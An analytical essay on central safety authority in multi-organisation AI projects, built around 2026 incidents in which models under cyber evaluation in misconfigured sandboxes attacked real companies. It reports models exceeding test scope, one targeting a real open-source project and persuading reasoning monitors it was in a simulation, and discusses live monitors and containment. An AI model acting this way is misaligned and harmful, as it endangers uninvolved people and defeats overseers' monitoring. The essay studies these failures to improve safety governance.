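# Central technical authority and safety in AI projects shared by several organisations

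## Shared AI projects and the case for one technical authority

Several organisations often build, test or release an AI system together. For example, one company trains the model, a second owns the data centres, a third writes the tests, and a government institute may run its own tests before the public gets access. Each has its own staff, budget and management, so no common boss can step in when they disagree about whether the system is safe enough, or when nobody has thought to check. The partners can give one person or body the power to decide for all of them, or they can keep deciding by agreement. This choice became more pressing in 2026, when AI models being tested in shared set-ups reached the open internet and broke into real companies' systems.

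### Four kinds of shared work

Microsoft and OpenAI have had a commercial partnership since 2019. Microsoft runs supercomputers on which OpenAI trains its models, and builds those models into its own products. In a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures the two companies set up in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and the board must review any model that reaches one before the model is first released or used in a product. Staff then wrote up the risks they had found and what they had done about them. GPT-4 went through this process. Microsoft, on its own, later ran a review of the model as it worked inside a product.

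OpenAI and Microsoft have since loosened their business terms. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner and a major shareholder. Its licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may serve customers from any cloud. The announcement does not mention joint safety review, so the 2023 description shows how such a board can work but may not reflect how the two companies make decisions today.

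A developer can also contract an outside firm to help with model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, works this way with Irregular, a company that builds test environments for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one common format, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic says it brings in outsiders because their scenarios are more varied than it could build alone and their assessments are independent.

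Such a test needs a harmless target to break into, so it runs in an isolated test environment, or sandbox, which is a set of computers on which a model can act without affecting anything outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three barriers: limits on the model's privileges, virtual machines (simulated computers that separate the model's work from the physical computer) and network controls that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Isolation often matters more in testing than in ordinary use. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters and monitoring it attaches to a released model, to find out what the underlying model can do, and it acknowledges that this is safe only with proper containment. In its work with Irregular, Anthropic supplied the model and the instructions, and Irregular supplied the environment. This was a joint evaluation, a test in which the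 developer and at least one other organisation each control part of the set-up.

Competing companies can agree on shared rules without building a product together. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the industry regulator for brokers in the United States (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Unnamed sources said the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (Prothom Alo, 2026), a Bengali account of the same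 reporting, adds that the body would turn the companies' safety pledges into testable standards. The founders were still discussing whether it would test models itself.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a network of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network dates from 2024, and its ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The UK coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. In 2026 the network completed its first set of recommendations for outside evaluators.

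Its members also test models together. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third round, which tested AI agents. These are systems that use a model to plan, call software tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. For the cybersecurity tests, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia first ran two benchmarks with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task, and then each varied the settings to see how the results changed. They wanted a common baseline because earlier rounds had shown that small changes in method can change results substantially.

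### Six decisions that keep coming up

In each of these arrangements somebody has to make the following decisions, or write the rules by which others make them.

- What the requirements are. OpenAI, for instance, now holds that frontier training should run with no live internet access.
- Whether the set-up meets them. For a sandbox this includes checking every route to the internet before the test begins, a step that Anthropic lists among those that could have prevented its 2026 incidents.
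- When a run starts and when it stops. A hold is an order that stops work until a stated condition is met. In July 2026 UK AISI stopped its own tests of OpenAI models after its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour, as OpenAI reported.
- Who may depart from a requirement. A waiver is recorded permission to do so. Running an unreleased model with its safeguards off is an obvious candidate for one, and Anthropic now makes outside partners meet certain requirements before they may do it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.
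- Whether to release a model, first to the developer's own staff and then to the public. OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage, and has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.
- Whom to tell when something goes wrong, and what to publish. Apollo Research is one of four organisations that agreed in November 2026 to place embedded evaluators at OpenAI, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms: OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

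### What central authority and discipline mean

A central technical authority is one person or body that sets a project's technical safety requirements and makes decisions about them that every partner must follow. An adviser, an auditor or a committee that the partners have to consult may have a lot of influence without that power, and there are several levels of authority in between. Under this definition, the partners still control money, hiring and commercial strategy. The authority does not have to do the checking itself, as long as it decides who does and whether the result is good enough.

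The Microsoft–OpenAI board looks fairly close to this, since both companies had agreed on the thresholds for sending a model to it. It is less clear whether its decisions bound them. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, although OpenAI had advised against the test. If that account is right, a partner could go ahead without the board's approval.

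To find out whether an authority keeps a project in order, one needs signs that an outsider could look up in the project's records. Discipline consists of four:

- The partners verify the requirements before work proceeds.
- A partner that wants to depart from a requirement gets a waiver first.
- When somebody with the right to do so orders a hold, the partners obey it.
- A partner that finds a fault reports it to all the others, and not only to its own management.

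The corresponding records are mundane: a dated check, a waiver with a name on it, the time between an order to stop and the actual stop, and the day each partner heard of a fault. Discipline is also narrower than safety. A project can show all four signs and still have an accident because its requirements were wrong, and an undisciplined project can avoid accidents for years by luck. But if serious accidents are rare, a comparison that counted only accidents would have very few cases to use.

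### The case for central authority

The argument runs through five premises.

1. Safety duties fall between partners.
2. A body whose decisions bind all partners can assign and enforce those duties.
3. If that body is independent, it will put safety before schedule.
4. Partners that own their staff, money and equipment will comply.
5. The body's errors and delays cost less than those of shared decision-making.

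The first four, if true, support the claim that central authority produces discipline. The fifth is needed for the further claim that the discipline is worth its drawbacks. Someone can accept the first and reject all the rest. The second and fourth are easy to confuse, because a formal right to command exists before anyone has tested whether an unwilling partner will obey.

Premise 1 concerns interfaces, the points where one partner's work depends on another's. It predicts failures in which each partner assumes something that neither has checked. Anthropic's account of its incidents fits this prediction. Anthropic had told the model that there was no internet access, but the environment had access, and neither company knew. Irregular also called the access unintentional in a statement that CyberScoop quotes. The premise would look weaker if the contract had clearly made one partner responsible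 for the check, because that partner would then have failed to carry out an assigned duty. It would also look weaker if single companies missed such checks just as often in their own sandboxes. All four incidents in The Next Web's count arose in evaluations that one vendor had built, so they could equally reflect a gap between partners or a weakness specific to that vendor.

The most useful cases for testing premise 2 are projects that changed their arrangements to give some body binding power, because they show whether previously unowned checks then got owners. Anthropic's new requirements for its partners are a small example of one party binding others. They also suggest the objection that a project with one strong customer may not need a separate authority, if that customer can get the checks done by making them a condition of the work. Cases in which a body had the power to assign duties,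 but too little information to see which ones were missing, would also count against the premise.

Testing premise 3 requires cases in which safety and schedule conflicted. In those cases, a body whose funding and staff careers lie outside the project should order expensive holds more readily than the project's own managers. Independent bodies approving work without proper scrutiny would be evidence against this. So would insiders stopping work voluntarily, which would suggest that independence is not needed. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example of insiders doing so, since the overseers it names for its safety determinations are an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth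 and rapid development ahead of safety.

Independence may also leave a body knowing less about the project, and an assessor will not delay a release over a problem he or she never learns about. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of OpenAI's four embedded assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

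Premise 4 gets real support only from cases where a partner obeyed against its own interests, for example by idling its staff and machines on another body's order and losing money as a result. A partner that would have stopped anyway shows very little about whether it would obey. The reported test in India is evidence against the premise, though it is a single case and the account is second-hand. A partner may also comply for a while and then stop complying. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has wide access to transcripts and staff for its investigation of Anthropic's incidents, but the agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says both sides must consent to any extension.

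Assessing premise 5 means weighing two kinds of error, letting unsafe work go ahead and stopping safe work, against the time each arrangement takes to decide. A central body may decide faster, but its mistakes affect every partner at once. Partners who decide together may catch one another's mistakes, but they may also wait for one another while a fault persists. The government institutes' joint test is a modest example of what several groups can find together. The institutes varied the settings and found that one model's accuracy fell as they raised the temperature, which controls how random its output is, while the other model's hardly changed. They also found software faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models had failed. However, a single body could have run the same variations, and no release date depended on the result. Stronger evidence would come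 from comparing similar projects under the two arrangements and counting the wrong approvals, wrong stops and days lost in each.

### The rival claim

Even if some duties in a shared project are left to no partner, the partners may not need a common authority. On the opposing view, agreement, shared standards and peer pressure are enough to get partners to carry out verification, request waivers, obey holds and report faults, without any single body whose decisions bind them all.

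The Paris call for AI safety and security, which Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies endorsed in November 2026, is a recent statement of this outlook. It commits its signatories to common technical standards and states that no single actor can manage all the risks. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that enforcement is unclear and that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. The accord between the White House and several AI companies will be easier to check because it now has dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

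Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends peer pressure. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Embedded evaluators are a fair test of whether such pressure works. Anthropic promised to admit them, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same in September 2026, and OpenAI had signed its four agreements by mid-November, though no authority over both companies existed to order it. Critics reply that Altman had spoken of "employee-like access" and that the assessors got much less. If OpenAI widens the access without compulsion, that will count in favour of peer pressure. It would be stronger evidence if a partner accepted an expensive hold that nobody had the power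 to impose. If the accord's dates pass with no auditor in place and no consequence for the companies, that will count against peer pressure.

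## Safety checks no partner owned: the 2026 evaluation incidents

During 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems while taking cybersecurity tests. Irregular, which built the test environments, has confirmed that the four developers' breaches were all part of one issue, as Constantin reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). These incidents are a good test of premise 1, that safety duties end up with no partner responsible for them, because the parties have published a fair amount about who did what. Nearly all of it, however, is their own account.

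### Who set up the tests and who checked them

Irregular is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. It chose the names of the fictional companies in the environment for Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's prompt, the instructions a model gets at the start of a run, wrongly described the environment as offline. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that it was, and neither reports testing the connection before the runs.

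Anthropic calls the cause a misconfiguration in some places and a misunderstanding in others. One careful engineer at Irregular could have found a wrong setting alone, whereas a misunderstanding involves two parties with different ideas of what they had agreed. Constantin reports that OpenAI also uses both words about its own case. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to internet access controls and calls the access unintentional, but it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers have it. Irregular's environments may therefore have sometimes been connected on purpose, without anyone comparing the settings for these tests with what the developers were telling their models. If so, the fault lay in the coordination between Irregular and the developers. Neither company has confirmed this.

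The prompt could have been a second safeguard, but it set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden information. Anthropic now thinks the model probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were off limits. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Irregular controlled that layer, and Anthropic had neither built nor inspected it.

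Nobody was watching closely enough to make up for this. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts, the records of what a model did, after the runs had finished. It had spent the spring tightening its own security, moving about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work, but it concedes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model, so a person or program watching live and able to end the run would have had plenty of time to act.

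Irregular says it missed the activity because the logs of a hacking test are full of expected hacking, so standard monitoring tools flag most of what a model is supposed to be doing. The real trouble also usually came late, after hundreds of steps. This reasonably explains why detection was hard, but not why nobody tested the connection, which would have required no judgement about what the model was doing.

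Whether any partner owned the check depends on the contracts. ComplexDiscovery points out that these are not in the public record, so we can't tell whether they left the check to nobody or gave it to a partner that failed to do it. Irregular says it plans to work with its customers on a clearer process for documenting each challenge's set-up, assumptions and parameters, which suggests that the old process left room for doubt. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is a sensible way to get things fixed, but it doesn't settle who had the duty at the time. I count this as moderate support for premise 1.

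### Rare incidents and a late discovery

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of those runs affected the same organisation. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure but covers several customers and a different set of tests.

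These rates count how often a model attacked an outsider. They would omit any run in which the connection was open but the model never used it, so they don't measure how well the companies had contained their tests. For premise 1, it would be more useful to know how many runs began in an environment that the developer wrongly thought was closed.

The low rate shows why reviewing a sample afterwards was a weak safeguard. A reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 6 per cent chance of picking at least one of the six. With a 10 per cent sample, the chance would still have been slightly under half. Testing the connection before a run avoids this problem, because the test can find an open connection whether or not the model ever uses it.

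The first review was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that the company's search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August because it had to gather records for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet properly begun. They contained a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. A much wider search then narrowed hundreds of millions of transcripts to 9.2 million for closer reading and found nothing else of similar severity.

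The sequence at Anthropic ran as follows.

- **January 2026:** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into outside systems. Nobody notices until August.
- **April:** The earliest of the three incidents in the first review takes place.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its models escaped from a test environment of its own and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- **23 July:** Prompted by OpenAI's news, Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cyber evaluations the same day.
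- **24 July:** It identifies the three incidents.
- **27 July:** It notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations. It manages to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.
- **30 July:** It publishes its account.

Anthropic ordered a hold within a day of suspecting a problem. Before that, the fault had gone unnoticed for about three months according to the July count, and more than six according to the September count. The review began only because another company had published an account of a different kind of incident.

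Anthropic's hold also stopped only Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had no power over Irregular's other customers, and it took four days, including a weekend, to tell Irregular, the only company that could close the environment to everyone. Irregular says it promptly disabled the affected evaluation after working on the issue with a customer. If another developer was running the same scenario between 23 and 27 July, no hold covered it. A central technical authority over all of Irregular's cyber tests could have stopped them on the first day if Anthropic had been required to report its suspicion to that authority immediately.

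Time pressure may have made checking harder. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations across several models. If a single run can last 34 hours, that leaves little time to recheck a set-up's connections. Irregular mentions these turnarounds as background without blaming them, and doesn't say who sets them.

Irregular's promise to document set-ups jointly would help with the misunderstanding, because a developer that has to sign off a line reading "internet access: on" is unlikely to tell its model that it has no access. But if both companies share a wrong assumption, they could sign a document that repeats it, and the error would remain unless somebody also tested the environment against the document. Irregular seems to accept this in part, as it also calls for revalidating evaluations before each run, mainly to make sure that a fictional company's name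 doesn't belong to a real one.

The choice of names shows how one missed check can affect several developers. In the main incident Irregular describes, its engineers picked a company name they believed to be fictional, but it matched a real domain. Models from several of Irregular's customers then targeted the real company. Each developer could have searched for the name, but none had much reason to, since choosing it was Irregular's job. Irregular did own this check, and says that it typically runs a background check on such names but that its initial review missed the match.

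### One fault, four announcements

Anthropic made the first announcement on 30 July. OpenAI reported its own incident at Irregular on 4 August, and Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement that same week. In mid-September, Bloomberg reported that Google had confirmed that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. The first three disclosures came within roughly eight days, while the report of Google's confirmation came about seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

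According to Constantin, Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. If it first heard of the problem from Anthropic on the 27th, it passed the news on within days. So fault reporting between partners, one of the four signs of discipline, went reasonably well once somebody knew, but no partner was responsible for telling everyone else.

On 7 August, Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported asking the company whether any clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not give further details. Irregular later said that it had already told all four developers by then. Its post says it timed its report to follow public comments from the relevant customers, out of respect for their processes. A supplier can hardly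 announce a customer's security incident on the customer's behalf, and I don't think Irregular had an easy choice. But this meant that the only company able to see the whole pattern left its customers to disclose it.

A shared duty to disclose would have changed what outsiders understood. For weeks the news looked like a series of separate breakouts by different models at different companies. Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models is a problem of model capabilities, whereas one faulty test environment is a problem of supplier management. A regulator or another testing firm would draw quite different lessons from each. With disclosure, other users of Irregular's environments would also have known straight away what to look for.

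A duty to report would probably have changed less for the victims. Irregular says the affected parties have been notified, and Anthropic contacted them three days before it published. Such a duty would not have revealed the January or April incidents any sooner either, because, as The Next Web observes, every duty of this kind begins only when a company knows about the incident. A duty to verify the environment would therefore have been more useful than a duty to report its failure.

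The wording of a reporting duty also affects which incidents it covers. Europe's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. Such a rule might not have applied at Irregular, where the path to the internet was open and it is debatable whether any model circumvented anything. ComplexDiscovery describes current American federal policy on private test environments as voluntary.

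Critics have also disputed how Irregular described the events. Its spokesperson stressed that the incidents involved no sandbox escape and no sophisticated cyber action. Martin objects that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that one model went to "extensive lengths" in its attack. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Anthropic also calls the techniques basic, and a simple attack can take a lot of persistence.

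The accounts differ more on how far the fault extended. Irregular writes that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic writes that each of its three incidents in July involved a different fictional scenario, and that all of them had internet access. Irregular may mean only the incident with the coinciding name. It explains in detail how that name came about but says much less about why the connection was open, because, it says, customers had already dealt publicly with the core security issues and it would concentrate on its own evaluations. It adds that its audit is continuing and that it will share further findings where relevant. This division of labour is reasonable if the customers know why the connection was open, but Anthropic explains it only as a "misunderstanding".

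These first accounts are best treated as provisional. In July Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. In September it partly withdrew this assessment after finding that its models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. It now regards the behaviour as misaligned, but still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

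METR is supposed to provide an independent account of who knew what. In early October it was still investigating, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If its initial eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. METR published a report on Anthropic the next day, but that report covers AI research at the company and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* No METR findings on the Irregular tests have come to light so far. Irregular has also promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, which it says will address internet access.

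### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

A month after its first disclosure, Anthropic assigned responsibility for most of the missing checks. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. The main practices are listed below.

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model itself. The configuration has to pass a check before every evaluation.
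- Before starting, the partner has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision and with no internet access. The model's instructions are to stop and report if it gets out.
- The partner confirms that the task can actually be solved, because models tend to look for other routes when it can't.
- Every prompt sets out the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may be false.
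- A monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise follows the run live. If the model goes beyond that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic first described these as best practices that it had asked partners to adopt. By September it was calling them requirements, and it can enforce them by withholding the model. Anthropic therefore comes close to being a central technical authority for its own tests. There is also something like a waiver for tests that need internet access. Anthropic and the evaluator will work out together whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope.

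This is decent evidence both for premise 2 and for the objection that a strong customer can assign the missing duties itself. Assigning them took about a month and needed no new institution, but the arrangement has several gaps.

Anthropic writes that the configuration, the check that mattered most, "should be verified before every evaluation begins", but doesn't say who should verify it. The list is addressed to the partners, so presumably they do, and Anthropic had said in July that it would carry out more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. Still, the published conditions don't require the partner to send Anthropic a record of the check, or Anthropic to approve it before the run starts, so if the partner forgets, Anthropic may again be the last to find out.

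Each developer can also bind a supplier only for its own tests. Irregular worked for at least four developers, and each could set different rules. A supplier would then have to run one environment under several sets of rules or apply the strictest. No customer could order a hold on the others' tests, so the problem of the four days in July would remain. An authority over the shared environment would need powers over Irregular on behalf of all its customers, which no single customer has.

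The customer here is the company whose model is being tested. These conditions give it a say in how realistic its outside evaluators' tests are allowed to be, which limits the independence it values in them. A developer that disliked a test could set conditions that are hard to meet. I have seen no sign that Anthropic has done so, and a ban on open internet access is easy to defend after these incidents. But the conditions give the tested company authority over its testers. As written, they would apply to any organisation with this kind of access, including a government institute. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, but nobody outside the company has a similar power over its own part of the set-up, such as a prompt that makes false statements.

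Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the old incidents and found that its new live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted this. Under the conditions, partners can use either a rule-based monitor or another model, so their choice could matter a good deal.

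### Do organisations miss fewer checks when they work alone?

If interfaces were the main cause of missed checks, a company that ran the whole set-up itself should do noticeably better. The evidence is mixed. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that its models had taken advantage of, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. A single owner therefore made similar mistakes, but with milder consequences. Anthropic doesn't give a count, so the two error rates can't be compared.

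A larger example comes from training. AI companies train models partly on automated tasks, called environments, that reward a model for succeeding. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for roughly a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent, including broken tasks and configuration errors. The environments had named owners inside the company, and automated monitors had been flagging faults, but some faults remained because human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms.

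ComplexDiscovery describes another case from outside Anthropic. The testing firm Frontier Security evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with benchmark software from UK AISI. Frontier's network rules blocked most of the internet but left open a site where the answers were publicly available, and the model copied them. This looks to me more like an ordinary oversight by Frontier, which ran the evaluation and set its network rules, than a fault at an interface between organisations. One might still call it an interface fault because the software came from elsewhere.

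These cases weaken the strong version of premise 1, in which the boundary between partners explains most missed checks. They are still consistent with a narrower version, in which a boundary adds one kind of failure to those a single organisation is already prone to. In this kind of failure, two competent organisations each act sensibly on a wrong belief about the other's work.

### When one body controlled the set-up

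UK AISI's own tests in July 2026 fit the premise less well, because almost every safety check had an owner. The institute built the environment, wrote the task, decided on internet access and ran the security monitoring. The model developers had also given it the ability to switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, models took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, some directed at real people and organisations.

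Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

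The institute had opened the internet connection deliberately, and everyone who needed to know about it knew. The connection let models download tools and made the test reflect what a capable human attacker can do. This was the institute's standard practice in cyber testing, though it used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Requiring somebody to own the decision on internet access would have made no difference, because somebody already owned it and decided wrongly.

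Other faults at the institute look much like those in the Irregular tests. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear unsolvable within its permitted scope. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the institute's technical report, notes that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Both faults occurred even though the institute's tests had a single owner.

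Single control did make a difference in stopping the tests. The institute's alarm about unusual data transfers came on the morning of 28 July. The team running the evaluation began investigating within minutes, and the institute had ended every run and isolated the machines within the hour. It had the records, the machines and the authority to act, and needed nobody else's agreement. Anthropic, by contrast, could stop its own runs in a day but depended on Irregular to close the environment.

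Even so, the activity was detected late. It had begun on 25 July, and the monitoring that caught it was not designed to watch evaluations. A reviewer reading samples of the transcripts while the tests were under way could easily have found it sooner. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were bad, so anyone who read ten transcripts at random would have had a better than 90 per cent chance of finding at least one bad run, whereas sampling was nearly hopeless at Irregular's rates.

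Disclosure was also simpler, because there was only one announcement to make, and it covered both developers' models. UK AISI published its report on 4 August, seven days after the alarm, having first notified GitHub, the platform on which much of the activity took place. Anthropic, the quickest of Irregular's customers to tell the public, also took seven days, from the start of its review on 23 July to its announcement on 30 July. UK AISI also went back over its older tests, and had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

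Later analysis makes it doubtful that clearer instructions would have been enough. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises two reports from 23 October. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The same set-up might therefore have caused no incident with a different model, and nobody would have had reason to question it. Even with a clear prompt, an owner can still need a network control or a live monitor that works when the model does not follow the prompt.

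For the Irregular incidents, one named person responsible for testing the connection before each evaluation would very probably have prevented the breaches with little effort. In the UK AISI runs, the same person would have found the connection open as planned and let the test proceed. Somebody with the standing to ask whether the plan was still a good one could have helped there. The institute has since decided that internet access must be justified each time, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic's conditions of 31 August would bring in a second organisation, because the developer and the tester now have to consider together whether a connected run can be halted in time. This joint review would let somebody question the decision at the boundary between partners,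 which hid the fault at Irregular.

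## What makes a safety decision binding on several organisations

Anthropic could impose new conditions on its outside testers because a tester that refused them would not get the model. Most shared projects lack such a simple way to enforce decisions. Each partner has its own directors, who answer to their own company, and a joint safety body can't dismiss them or stop their pay. Under Premise 2, the body's decisions can bind such partners anyway. Whether this is realistic depends on the body's rights and on what would happen to a partner that ignored it.

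### Six grades of decision right

A safety body's "oversight" of a release can mean very different powers. Suppose a developer has shared an unreleased model with a cloud company, which wants to try it on search users in one country from Monday. The two companies have a joint safety board, and their rules require tests for abusive replies before any member of the public uses a model. The tests are only half done. What happens on Monday depends on the board's rights, listed here from weakest to strongest.

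- To be informed: the cloud company emails the board on Friday and starts on Monday. The board at least knows what to look for if users complain.
- To be consulted: the company has to ask the board's opinion. The board objects that the tests aren't finished, and the company starts anyway, perhaps with fewer users.
- To publish an objection: the trial goes ahead unless the company fears the publicity more than the delay.
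- To place a hold: the board orders a stop, and the trial waits until the tests are complete.
- To grant or refuse waivers: the trial can't start without the board's permission. The company has to explain why it can't wait, and the board can refuse or attach conditions, such as a limit of 500 users.
- To decide alone: the board can refuse, approve or rewrite the requirement, and nobody can overrule it. It could also start the trial on Monday against the advice of the developer's own safety staff.

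A central board's decisions become binding when it has the power to put work on hold. With any weaker power, a partner that disagrees can carry on without breaking any rule. A hold stops a trial only if the board hears about it in time and acts, whereas a company that needs a waiver is in breach if it starts without one, even if the board never notices. NASA's rules on waivers, for instance, put the burden on whoever wants to depart from a requirement.

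The order is only approximate, because a hold that a project manager can lift the next morning may achieve less than a public objection from somebody investors listen to. Real arrangements also mix the grades. Under the safety framework that OpenAI published in December 2023, an advisory group reviewed safety reports and sent them to the company's leadership and board of directors at the same time, as ETV Bharat reported. The leadership made the decision, and the directors could reverse it. That right is formally strong, but in the invented case it would help only if the directors read the report over the weekend.

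People may share less information with a safety body that has the right to publish its objections. This concern came up in 2024, when current and former staff of AI companies asked for protection if they warned the public about risks. In an exchange quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might disclose confidential information. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience suggests that people will accept a possible delay from someone they trust, but it doesn't really answer Achiam's worry about disclosure outside the company. A joint board that can publish objections but can't stop anything may therefore learn less than a board with neither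 power.

### Why a partner with its own board would obey

The most obvious way to make a safety decision binding is by law. A regulator can fine a company or ban its product even if the directors disagree, and a treaty can give a joint body powers over its members' project. The Director-General of ITER, the international fusion experiment, has powers of this kind. In its 2023 paper for the AI Safety Summit, Microsoft supported a globally coordinated licensing regime for highly capable models, under which licensed companies would share information closely with their regulators. Such a regime would have given some release decisions legal force, but laws take years to make and usually apply only in the jurisdiction that makes them.

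Partners can also bind themselves by contract, which is faster. Each agrees to follow the board's decisions and to face a penalty for any breach. Suppose that a partner would gain G by ignoring a hold, that the penalty is F, and that the others would discover the breach and collect the penalty with probability p. A partner that cared only about money would obey when pF is greater than G. If p is one in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. Ordinary damages may fall well short of that, because an unauthorised trial that ends without an accident causes no obvious loss for a court to compensate. The contract would therefore need to fix a sum in advance or include a right to end the partnership.

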